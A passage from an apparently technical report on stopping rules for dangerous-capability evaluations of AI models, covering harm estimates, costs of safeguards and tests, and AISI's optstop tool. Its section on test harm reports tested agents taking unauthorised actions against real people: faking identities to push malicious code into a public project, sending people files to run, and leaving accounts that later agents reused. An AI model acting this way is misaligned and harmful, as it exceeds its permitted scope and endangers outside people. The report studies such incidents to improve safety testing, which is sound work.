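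This took so much expert time that the human panel covered only the ransomware model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced estimates for all nine models by simulating five experts. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely value for annual harm from the ransomware attacks was $103 million, and their 95th percentile ($1,749 million) was about 200 times their 5th ($8.8 million).

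L is an expected loss, so the evaluator needs the mean of each distribution, and a long upper tail pulls the mean well above the most likely value. The small difference between the most likely values, $103 million with AI and $102 million without, therefore doesn't show that AI adds almost nothing. A lognormal distribution, a standard choice for quantities with long upper tails, has a mean of about $450 million when fitted to the two ends of the range with AI. The evaluator would then subtract from this the mean without AI, which is probably also higher than $102 million.

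The simulated experts' estimates may also have been too low. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile, so using a typical value would understate L.

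Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones were fully reliable. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and had apparently ignored that estimate. In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' figures implied that AI reduced the harm, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

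The figures are also out of date. The best model they cover solved 55% of Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues now exclude that benchmark because leading models solve about 93% of it. For an AI able to complete every task in both benchmarks, the simulated experts estimated annual harm at between $30 million and $2.91 billion.

### From annual harm to L

In the running example, suppose that releasing a hazardous model would raise the number of gangs to 20, the attempts per gang to 250 and the chance of success to 15%, while the harm per success stayed at $0.8 million. The annual harm would be 20 × 250 × 0.15 × $0.8 million, or $600 million. Subtracting the $102 million that would occur without the release leaves about $500 million a year. If the release decision stands for two years, L is about $1,000 million.

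The factors are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If all four true values were 50% above the new estimates, the annual harm would be about five times as high, and L would be about 5,900. The switching probability would fall from 0.1 to about 0.017.

These estimates assume that attackers can use all of the model's abilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, makes the same assumption. Its participants estimated an attacker's chance of success given access to the model's capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by having its weights. This fits the definition of L, which assumes no extra safeguards. An evaluator who has already reduced L to allow for safeguards shouldn't count the same prevented harm again as a benefit of restriction.

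### A broader estimate, and the gap in biology

An estimate for one type of crime leaves out most of what a capable hacking model might do. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that all cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much AI would add to each. For public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they put the added harm at $67.9 billion a year.

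This is far higher than the 1,000 in the running example, mostly because it covers all cybercrime. The baseline matters as much as the effect of AI, because the added harm is proportional to the baseline. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. At the ends of the 90% interval, the added harm would be about $14 billion or $136 billion.

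Anterola and colleagues set the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, which holds across the whole interval for the baseline. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them (an e of about 0.985 in the terms used earlier for partial safeguards). Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

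Their estimate also leaves out AI's benefit to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. An evaluator can subtract the defenders' benefit from L or count it in K as a benefit that restriction removes, but shouldn't do both.

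For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence for a figure. They describe a chain of six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Language models mainly help with information, while several stages depend on materials and practical laboratory skill. If those stages remain very unlikely to succeed, better information may do little to raise the chance of completing the chain. But some stages can be completed in more than one way. An attacker with two independent ways to obtain an agent, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 36% chance of getting one, so a risk estimate that included only one way would be too low.

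Without an estimate of L, an evaluator can still calculate the value above which restricting is better. With K = 100 and h = 0.05, that value is K/h, or 2,000. Experts who can't agree on the expected harm from a biological attack may still agree that it exceeds $2 billion.

### Adding up the cost of safeguards

K includes everything that the developer and its customers give up because of the restriction. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the extra safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI as a combination of stronger internal security and measures against misuse in deployment. The 100 in the running example might consist of:

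| Component | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The release slips by a month | 40 |
| Lost use | Some customers never get access | 30 |
| False refusals | Filters block 2 million harmless requests, at $5 each | 10 |
| Security work | The developer protects the weights and monitors use | 20 |

Little evidence on these costs has been published, and few of the figures are in money. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, gives an example of delay before a release. On false refusals, Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, gave four models 73 harmless science questions that a beginner might ask. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and appeared to refuse some questions wrongly. To use such results, an evaluator would need to know how often real users ask similar questions and what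 each refusal costs them.

K should include only costs that the developer could avoid by releasing normally. If the developer will do the security work anyway, K is 80. A month's delay also loses less than a month's full benefit if customers can use an older model in the meantime.

K determines both the switching probability and, as shown earlier, the maximum value of testing. L is 1,000 and s is 0.3 throughout the table.

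| K | q* | Highest possible EVPI | Value of first round at h = 0.05 | Value of first round at h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 38 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 160 | 12 | 48 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 240 | 9 | 36 |

Cheap safeguards can make testing unnecessary. If K fell to 40, the first round at h = 0.05 would be worth 4.4, less than its cost of 5, and the developer should restrict the model without testing. Overstating K can make an unnecessary round look worthwhile. At h = 0.20, a developer with a true K of 100 should restrict without running the round, but if it doubled K to 200 by exaggerating its lost sales, restriction would look no better than release. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the components of K as well as the total.

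### Adding up the cost of a round

Computing is the easiest part of c to measure and often a small part of the total. When AISI tested models on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, paid from under $1 to nearly $100 per run. At $10 each, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000, or 0.01 in the units of the running example.

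At h = 0.05, each additional percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $900 million, or $450,000, which would pay for 45,000 runs at $10 each. An evaluator facing losses on this scale has little reason to save money by cutting runs short.

Irregular proposes a different measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The measure helps show whether a criminal could afford an attack. But it isn't a stopping rule for hazard testing, because the budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small for the hardest tasks.

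Specialist staff usually cost more than computing. In a review of its first year, AISI said building its evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $750,000. Once a suite exists, though, c should include only the extra hours the next round needs.

Delay can cost more than computing and staff combined. If a month's delay costs 40, as in the breakdown of K, a three-day delay costs 4. The c of 5 in the running example could consist of 0.1 for computing, 0.9 for staff and 4 for delay. If the testers can run the round while other work on the release continues, the delay cost disappears and c falls to 1. With independent rounds, the evaluator should then stop after eight failures instead of three. Starting the tests early could therefore change the decision much more than lowering the price of tokens.

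### When the test does harm

A test can also harm people outside the organisation that runs it. This nearly happened at AISI in July 2026, while testers were comparing two simulated networks used for hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran seven models 122 times in total. They had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

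In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

The actions took place from 25 July until 28 July, when a security alert about data leaving the system led staff to stop the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

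Testers can't easily turn these results into a probability for their next round. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of all runs and in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) with Mythos 5. But a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Some faulty task instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the intended limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

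Even without outside harm, the incident took up staff time and delayed testing. AISI had to investigate, contact the people affected and work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them, which took work from several teams. A pause like this does further harm if developers have to make release decisions without the results of the missing tests.

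AISI described its incident as one of several across the sector. The software company Hexnode reports that a faulty test setup at OpenAI let a model exploit a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

The possible harm from a test grows with the model's abilities. AISI said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two models, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An evaluator should therefore re-estimate this part of c for each new model.

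### Adding the risk of harm to the example

Suppose an incident during a round would cause a loss of 300, including outside harm, the investigation and any pause in testing. The table starts from h = 0.05 and adds the expected loss to the original cost of 5.

| Chance of an incident per round | c | Failures before stopping | h on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 2.5% |
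| 2% | 11 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 3% | 14 | 0 | 5.0% |

At 3%, the first round costs more than the 13.5 it is worth, so the developer should release the model without running that round. The reason is that this way of testing the model is too dangerous to be worthwhile, not that the model is safer.

The table assumes that a harmless model is as likely to cause an incident as a hazardous one. If only a hazardous model could cause one, a 1% chance of an incident in the first round would mean a 20% chance if the model is hazardous. Each failure lowers h, so it would also make an incident in the next round less likely. The expected loss from an incident would be 3 in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The third round would cost 6.5 and be worth 6.8, so the evaluator should run it and stop after three failures, as in the original example.

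Testers can also pay to reduce the risk. If controls on internet access cost 1 per round and cut the chance of an incident from 2% to 0.2%, c falls from 11 to 6.6, and three rounds are again worth running. But the controls may also take away tools that a real attacker would have. If they lowered s from 0.3 to 0.2, the first round would be worth only 9, and its net value would be 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 without them. People outside the organisation would be safer, but the testers would be more likely to miss the hazardous capability.

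## Looking more than one round ahead

An evaluator who considers one round at a time would not test a model at h = 0.20, because a single failure leaves h above the switching probability of 0.1. Several failures in a row could bring h below 0.1, but the single-round formulas don't include that possibility.

### Valuing a plan instead of a round

The myopic calculation compares stopping now with running one more round and then stopping. The non-myopic calculation compares stopping now with the best available plan, where a plan sets out what the evaluator will do after each possible result. Let V(h) be the lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve from hazard probability h onwards, including the cost of future rounds. If successes are conclusive:

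V(h) = min{ hL, K, c + hsK + (1 − hs)V(h′) }

The three terms are the expected losses from releasing now, restricting now and running another round. The third term adds the cost of the round, the cost of restricting the model if the round succeeds, and the expected loss V(h′) if it fails, where h′ is the lower hazard probability after a failure. The myopic calculation replaces V(h′) with the smaller of h′L and K, as if testing had to end after the next round.

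V appears on both sides of the equation, so the evaluator can't calculate it directly. Backward induction solves this by limiting the number of rounds, finding the best choice after the last one, and working back to the start. Suppose three rounds fit before the decision date and h starts at 0.20.

| Failures so far | h | Release now | Restrict now | Run another round | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
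| 3 | 0.079 | 79.0 | 100 | Not possible | Release |
| 2 | 0.109 | 109.1 | 100 | 84.7 | Run |
| 1 | 0.149 | 148.9 | 100 | 90.4 | Run |
| 0 | 0.200 | 200.0 | 100 | 95.9 | Run |

After three failures, the developer would release the model, with an expected loss of 79.0. After two failures, another round of testing adds 5 to the loss. It has a 3.3% chance of leading to a restriction, with a loss of 100, and otherwise ends in a third failure, with the expected loss of 79.0. The expected total is 84.7, which is lower than the 100 from restricting immediately. Repeating this calculation for one failure and then for none gives an expected loss of 95.9 at the start, so the evaluator should begin testing.

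This calculation is short because the single number h summarises everything the evaluator has learned. When the whole history matters, the calculation grows quickly. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter from UCLA, gives the example of 20 observations with ten possible values each, which is too much for a computer. An evaluator with several methods, graded scores and failures that share causes will usually need an approximation.

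### The run from h = 0.20

Three rounds are enough to justify starting, but allowing more rounds gives a higher expected total. The next table shows this total for plans that stop at the first success or after a fixed number of failures.

| Most rounds allowed | h if all fail | Decision if all fail | Saving before testing costs | Expected testing cost | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | Restrict | 0 | 0 | 100 |
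| 1 | 0.149 | Restrict | 0 | 5.0 | 105.0 |
| 2 | 0.109 | Restrict | 0 | 9.7 | 109.7 |
| 3 | 0.079 | Release | 18.3 | 14.2 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 0.057 | Release | 36.8 | 18.5 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 0.040 | Release | 49.7 | 22.8 | 73.0 |
| 6 | 0.029 | Release | 58.8 | 26.9 | 68.1 |
| 7 | 0.020 | Release | 65.2 | 31.1 | 65.9 |
| 8 | 0.014 | Release | 69.6 | 35.1 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 0.010 | Release | 72.7 | 39.2 | 66.5 |

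The best plan allows up to eight rounds and has an expected total loss of about 65.5, compared with 100 under the myopic rule. Of the 65.5, 35.14 comes from testing, 18.85 from restricting the model after a success, and 11.53 from harm caused by a capability that all eight rounds miss.

The range of hazard probabilities that justify testing also widens. For a single round it was 0.0185 to 0.130. With no limit on the number of rounds, it is 0.0185 to about 0.58, but near the top of that range the evaluator has to be ready for 13 failures.

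Two failures alone are worse than no testing, so the decision date matters. If each round takes three days and the developer has to decide within a week, only two rounds fit, and the developer should restrict the model without running either. How the organisation approves spending also matters. A manager who applied the myopic rule to each request would refuse the first round. If persuaded to fund it, the manager would then refuse the second, because h would be 0.149 and the next round would still be worth nothing alone. The manager should instead approve or refuse the whole series at once, and any approval should include an instruction to stop if a round succeeds.

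The plan also carries about a 1.2% chance that the developer will release a hazardous model after eight failures and lose 1,000. Restriction avoids that risk, so a risk-averse developer might reasonably restrict the model and accept the loss of 100 instead.

More seriously, the plan assumes independent rounds. Suppose one-tenth of the hazard is beyond the method's reach, however often the evaluator repeats it, and each round still has a 0.3 chance of revealing the rest. The best plan has an expected total of 82.8, so the saving falls by half, from 34.5 to 17.2. If one-fifth is out of reach, the best total is 99.7 and the saving almost disappears. An evaluator who can't say why a sixth attempt might succeed after five failures should treat restriction as the better choice.

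### When the myopic rule is enough

For the run from h = 0.05, looking further ahead makes no difference. Chow and Robbins described the general condition in 1961 and called it the monotone case. A stopping problem is monotone if, once the next round is not worth running, no later round will be either, whatever the results.

If the number of rounds is limited, the myopic rule is optimal in every monotone problem. The proof uses backward induction. Suppose the myopic rule calls for stopping now. Because the problem is monotone, the rule will also call for stopping at every later stage. At the last stage where another round is possible, that round isn't worth running, so stopping is best. At the stage before that, continuing would mean running one round and then stopping, which isn't worth doing either. The same argument applies to each earlier stage, back to the present.

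If h starts at 0.05 and s is constant, the value of the next round is 270h, which falls with each failure while the cost stays at 5. After three failures the value drops below 5 and stays there. After a success, h equals 1, the developer restricts the model, and further rounds have no value. The problem is therefore monotone, and the plan found by looking one round ahead, with an expected total of about 35.2, is the best of all plans.

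At h = 0.20 the condition fails. Under the myopic rule, the evaluator would stop before the first round, and would also stop after one failure. But after two failures h is 0.109 and the third round is worth 20.3 at a cost of 5, so the evaluator would run it under the same rule if they got that far.

The result needs a further condition when there is no limit on the number of rounds, because an endless problem may behave differently from a long one. *Sequential Decisions* gives an example in which a player tosses a fair coin and may stop at any time. One tail permanently reduces the reward to zero. After n heads and no tails, the reward is 2ⁿ × 2n/(n + 1), which is 2 after one head, 5.33 after two and 12 after three.

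One more toss always looks worthwhile until a tail appears. For example, a player with 2 has an even chance of 5.33 or nothing, an average of 2.67. Under the myopic rule, the player therefore continues until a tail appears, which is certain to happen eventually, and ends up with nothing. A player who decided beforehand to stop after ten tosses would expect about 1.82. The myopic rule is the worst possible strategy even though the problem is monotone, since after a tail there is never a reason to continue. There is no best strategy, because planning one more toss always raises the expected reward slightly, bringing it closer to 2 without reaching it.

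The problem arises when the reward can grow without limit. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a condition that rules out such cases, which is roughly that the payoff splits into a bounded part and a cost that only accumulates. The running example meets this condition because the loss from the final decision lies between 0 and 1,000 and each round adds a cost of 5.

The monotone case also covers searches for many small problems instead of one decisive capability. The chapter's example is proofreading, where each reading and each remaining misprint costs money. Suppose the number of minor vulnerabilities in a model follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, each round finds each remaining one with probability 0.3, and each one left in place costs 8. The first round is worth 10 × 0.3 × 8, or 24, and each later round is worth 70% of the one before. If a round costs 5, the evaluator should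 run exactly five, because the fifth is worth 5.8 and the sixth only 4.0. The evaluator can fix that number in advance because, under these assumptions, the number found so far carries no information about how many remain.

### Thresholds and set-up costs

The run from h = 0.05 was monotone because sensitivity and cost were constant. If either changes between rounds, the myopic rule can stop too early even when release is the default.

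Sensitivity can stay near zero until the budget passes a threshold, as in AISI's simulated network attack, which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose each round extends every attempt by 10 million tokens and costs 5, mostly in delay. The first two extensions can't reveal the capability, and the third has a sensitivity of 0.6. Under the myopic rule, the first extension has a value of zero, so testing stops with an expected loss of 50. All three extensions cost 15 and are worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 900, or 27, so running them would lower the expected total, including testing costs, from 50 to 38.

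The problem comes partly from how the evaluator has divided the work into rounds. An evaluator who knew where the threshold was would treat 30 million tokens as one round and get the right answer from the myopic rule, but evaluators usually don't know. If the third extension has only a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, and otherwise no affordable budget would cross it, the three extensions are worth 13.5 and the evaluator should not run them. The chance has to be at least 56% to justify the cost.

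A large set-up cost before a series of cheap rounds has a similar effect. Suppose the testers could build an automated tool for 15, after which each round would cost 1 instead of 5, with the same sensitivity of 0.3. The first round with the tool costs 16 and is worth 13.5, so testers following the myopic rule would not build it. They would run the ordinary rounds instead, for an expected total of 35.2. But with the tool built, up to eight rounds are worth running, which lowers the expected total to 30.4, including the cost of the tool. The case for building it is stronger if the testers can use it again on the next model.

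### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The value of something is concave in its quantity when each extra unit adds no more than the one before. In the run from h = 0.20, successive rounds add 0, 0, 18.3, 18.5, 13.0, 9.1, 6.4 and 4.4 to the saving before testing costs. This saving is not concave in the number of rounds, since the third round adds more than the second.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz drew attention to this property of information in 1984. Whitmeyer explains the intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024). When there is a finite number of options, each is the best choice over a range of beliefs. If the decision maker's belief is well inside one of these ranges, evidence that moves it only slightly won't change the choice. Restriction is the best choice for every h from 0.1 to 1, so evidence that moves h only slightly from 0.20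 is worthless. The original result assumed a finite number of possible states and test results, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) gives more general conditions for it.

Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and who chooses its form. If the decision maker can choose the most useful form for each amount, the value is concave and even the first small amount is worth something. With the least useful form, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost any starting belief.

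In the running example at h = 0.20, one ordinary round reduces uncertainty about the model by 0.15 bits of Shannon entropy. A 21% chance of learning the whole truth would reduce it by the same amount on average. Yet the ordinary round is worth nothing, while the chance of learning the whole truth is worth 21% of the EVPI of 80, or about 17.

At h = 0.05, even a very weak round has some value, because a conclusive success would raise h to 1. The value is proportional to the round's sensitivity, so a round with a sensitivity of 0.01 has a small value of 0.45.

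Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied how to divide a fixed testing budget among several alternatives. They found that the value of testing is "eventually concave", meaning it has diminishing returns once each alternative has been measured enough times. Before that point, spreading the budget evenly can waste it. With many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely is often better.

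The same holds for a testing team with eight rounds to divide among eight separate models, each with h = 0.20 and the usual losses. One round for each model would change no decision, so it would save nothing. All eight rounds on one model would save 69.6, and four rounds on each of two models would save 73.6. The team should test two models, and the developer should restrict the other six untested. An equal share of the testing would not have helped the developers of those six models, though the choice may look unfair to them.

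### Fixed and sequential samples

An evaluator who plans several rounds can fix the number in advance or decide after each result whether to continue. *Sequential Decisions* compares the two approaches in an example from the statistician Morris DeGroot. There are two states and two acts, and choosing the wrong act loses b. Each observation costs c. It has probability α of being uninformative, and otherwise it identifies the true state with certainty. The decision maker currently assigns probability p to the less likely state.

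Without any observations, the expected loss is pb. With a fixed sample of n observations, the decision maker remains ignorant only if all n are uninformative, so the expected total is:

pbαⁿ + cn

Suppose p is 0.2, b is 500, α is 0.7 and c is 5. The loss without observations is 100. The best fixed sample is six observations, with an expected total of 41.8.

Someone who can stop early does better, because no more observations are needed after one has given the answer. With the same limit of six, the expected number of observations falls from 6 to 2.9, and the expected total falls to 26.5. With no limit, the best rule is to continue until an observation gives the answer, which lowers the expected total further, to c/(1 − α), or 16.7.

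This rule never stops without an answer because an uninformative observation leaves the decision maker where they were. The probability is still 0.2, and the next observation is still worth 0.3 × 100, or 30, at a cost of 5. If the first observation was worth buying, so is the next one, however many have been uninformative. The money already spent doesn't change this, although there is no limit on what an unlucky decision maker might pay.

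In elicitation, each failed round lowers h, and with it the expected harm that further testing could prevent, so eventually another round isn't worth its cost. The other difference is that DeGroot's observations can identify either state, while an evaluator who clears a model must still have some doubt when they stop.

Stopping early also saves less in elicitation. The best fixed batch from h = 0.20 is seven rounds, with an expected total of 69.8, compared with 65.5 for the sequential plan. The gap is small because the capability is probably absent, and if it is, no success will end testing early.

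A fixed batch can even be cheaper if its rounds can run at the same time. Suppose delay accounts for 4 of the 5 that a round costs. Twelve simultaneous rounds would incur the cost of delay once and the cost of computing and staff twelve times, or 16 in all, and the expected total would fall to 38.5. However, the evaluator could not learn from each failure before designing the next attempt, so simultaneous rounds are more likely to fail for the same reason.

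### Approximations that an evaluator can use

The myopic rule is a good place to begin because it can err only by stopping too early. If running one more round and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best plan also continues (provided that a best plan exists, which it does when losses are bounded). Only a decision to stop needs checking. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* suggests using the one-round calculation until it indicates stopping, then looking two rounds ahead, then three.

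How far to look depends on how many failures it would take to change the decision. Odds make this easy to calculate. The odds that the model has the capability are h/(1 − h), and each failure multiplies them by 1 − s. The number of failures needed to bring h down to q* is therefore:

n = ln[ (odds at q*) / (odds at h) ] / ln(1 − s)

At h = 0.20 the odds are 0.25, and at the switching probability they are 0.111. With s = 0.3, n is 2.3, so the evaluator has to look at least three rounds ahead. It is worth also considering plans a few rounds longer, because the shortest plan that could change the decision may save less than it costs. At h = 0.30, for example, four failures would change the decision, but only a plan of five or more rounds is worth its cost.

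The same check corrects the earlier result for a loss of 3,000 at h = 0.05, where testing was not worthwhile under the myopic rule. Two failures bring h below the switching probability of 0.033. The expected total cost is 86 for a two-round plan and 51 for the best plan, which has up to seven rounds. The latter is about half the cost of restricting the model.

A simpler method is to calculate what batches of two, three, five or ten rounds would be worth and continue if any batch is worth more than it costs. This also accounts for budget thresholds and set-up costs. Fletcher and Stevenson's batch policy for document searches works on a similar principle. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* explains Frazier and Powell's method, which is to find the batch size with the highest average value per measurement. At h = 0.20 that size is five rounds, which are worth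 49.7 together, or about 9.9 each, roughly twice what they cost.

Comparing fixed batches can still miss a plan whose value comes from checking an early result. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a case in which a statistician pays for each observation used to estimate an average. A statistician who looks only one or two observations ahead would not start, and no fixed batch is worth its cost either. But taking one observation and then deciding whether to stop or continue to 41 is worthwhile. An evaluator considering an expensive series of rounds should ask whether a cheap pilot could show that the series is pointless.

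The EVPI limits the average length of a worthwhile plan, a general result that Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations*. At h = 0.20 the limit is the EVPI of 80 divided by the cost of 5 per round, or 16 rounds, and the best plan uses 7.0 on average. Individual runs can exceed the limit. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best plan always stops eventually but has some chance of continuing past any given number of steps. An evaluator can therefore use the limit to reject a proposal for 20 rounds that has little chance of ending early, but not to cut off a sequential plan that has run long through bad luck.

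An evaluator with several methods also has to choose their order. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* deals with an object hidden in one of several boxes, where searching the right box may still miss it. If the reward for finding the object is the same in every box, the best strategy is either to search the box with the highest chance of success per dollar or to stop. When release is the default, finding the capability saves 900 whichever method reveals it, so the result applies here too.

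Suppose there is a 0.03 chance of a capability that only prompting could reveal and a 0.02 chance of one that only fine-tuning could reveal. Prompting has a sensitivity of 0.3 and costs $5 million, and fine-tuning has a sensitivity of 0.9 and costs $8 million. The chance of success per million dollars is 0.0018 for prompting and 0.00225 for fine-tuning, so the evaluator should fine-tune first, even though fine-tuning costs more and targets the less likely capability. If fine-tuning fails, the evaluator should try prompting.

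*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a place that nobody can search and a penalty for giving up. If the size of the penalty meets a certain condition, the searcher can decide when to stop by looking as many steps ahead as there are searchable places. This result doesn't transfer directly to elicitation, where giving up does harm only if the capability exists, but it suggests that an evaluator with three methods should look at least three rounds ahead.

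### How much the approximations lose

Hay and colleagues tested several stopping policies on a related problem, in which a program runs simulations to decide which of 25 actions to take and incurs a penalty for each simulation. They found that the myopic policy often stopped far too early. As the penalty shrank, the policy's results stopped improving, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change which action it chose.

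Their alternative, the "blinkered" policy, evaluates any number of further simulations but only of one action at a time. In 1,000 trials, it clearly outperformed every other policy they tested across a wide range of costs. It's also much easier to compute than the best plan, because the program solves 25 small problems instead of one enormous one. The equivalent in elicitation would be to work out the best series of rounds for each method as if the others didn't exist, then begin with the most valuable series.

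In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that rely on stored information, such as a customer's address, to take irreversible actions. Before acting, an agent can pay to check the information, or it can decline to act. This resembles the choice between releasing, testing and restricting a model. In 2,000 simulated cases with several checks that differed in price and reliability, they compared a fixed policy, a policy that looks one check ahead after each result, and an exact planner.

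| Policy | Expected loss, including checks | Excess over exact planner | Average spent on checks | Cases with more than one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.455 | 0.075 | 3.75 | 0% |
| One check ahead | 0.424 | 0.043 | 4.01 | 6.8% |
| Exact planner | 0.381 | 0 | 2.55 | 38.4% |

Looking one check ahead removed about 42% of the excess loss. The exact planner spent over a third less on checks, so the remaining loss did not come from spending too little. A one-step policy assigns value to a check only if that check alone could change the decision. This probably led it to buy expensive, reliable checks where two cheap ones would have been enough. An evaluator who uses the myopic rule to choose between methods could make the same mistake and run one elaborate round when a series of simple ones would be better value.

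In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the one-step policy did stop too early. On a set of development tasks, it approved only 17% of the safe actions, because no single check could justify going ahead and so it declined without checking. They then let the policy look two checks ahead whenever no single check was worth running. It approved 100% of the safe actions, and average spending on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21. Neither version approved any harmful actions. This is the same failure as at h = 0.20, except that here looking two checks ahead was enough to correct it.

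On the main test, the two-step version matched the exact planner on every measure reported. Wang and colleagues caution that this agreement is within their model of the problem. Both planners used the same estimated probabilities, costs and reliabilities, so any errors in those estimates would have affected both. The researchers also expect two steps to be too few where longer sequences of checks depend on one another.

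## How the rule compares with the stopping rules evaluators use

Planning several rounds ahead requires estimates of five quantities, and most evaluators use rules that require fewer. They stop when a score is precise enough, when it no longer rises, when more testing would be too burdensome, or when they have put in a required amount of effort.

### When the score is precise enough

In an ordinary evaluation, the model attempts every task the same number of times, even if the result is clear after the first few attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* introduces optstop, AISI's free tool for ending such runs early. As results come in, optstop estimates the model's success rate and a 97% credible interval, a range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. By default, it stops once this interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies this test to repeated attempts at one task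 and to whole groups of tasks. When the estimate for a group is precise enough, optstop skips the remaining tasks.

If results vary a lot, making the interval that narrow may take an impractical number of attempts. The tool therefore has a second criterion, stabilisation. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat and not getting steeper, because more data would then add little precision. A group that meets neither criterion runs to its full planned length.

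Low scores need more care because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero even if the model would succeed once in several hundred attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a short guide to the tool, warns that "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 point instead of 5, and it also requires the line to be five times flatter.

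A simple calculation gives an idea of how much difference this makes. If the evaluator starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then after n failures and no successes the 97% interval runs from zero to:

1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1))

This falls below 5 points after 68 failures and below 1 point after 348. The statistical model in optstop is more complicated, so its exact numbers would differ.

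AISI tried the tool in nine settings, which combined three types of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each. AISI ran all the attempts and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the scores would have differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fivefold caution did not affect these results, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%. *Knowing When to Stop* reports a separate check of that mechanism. It also reports simulations of pass-or-fail tests in which nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, so results can be less certain than they look.

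The experiment shows that optstop can estimate an average from few attempts, but a hazardous capability may show up in only one task. In the setting with the largest saving, the tool would have stopped after 54 attempts, leaving at least 146 of the 200 tasks untried. Those were harmless writing tasks, but if only one task in a suite of 200 hacking tasks could reveal a hazardous capability, 54 attempts in random order would have at most a 27% chance of including it. The fivefold caution would help only if the model's average score were below 1%.

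A more basic limitation is that optstop measures performance under one set-up, with a given prompt, set of tools and token budget, so it can't estimate whether a better set-up would reveal more capability. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 400 times in a row with one agent scaffold. By the simple calculation, the interval runs from zero to 0.9%. That is narrow enough even with the fivefold caution, so testers who follow the precision rule stop.

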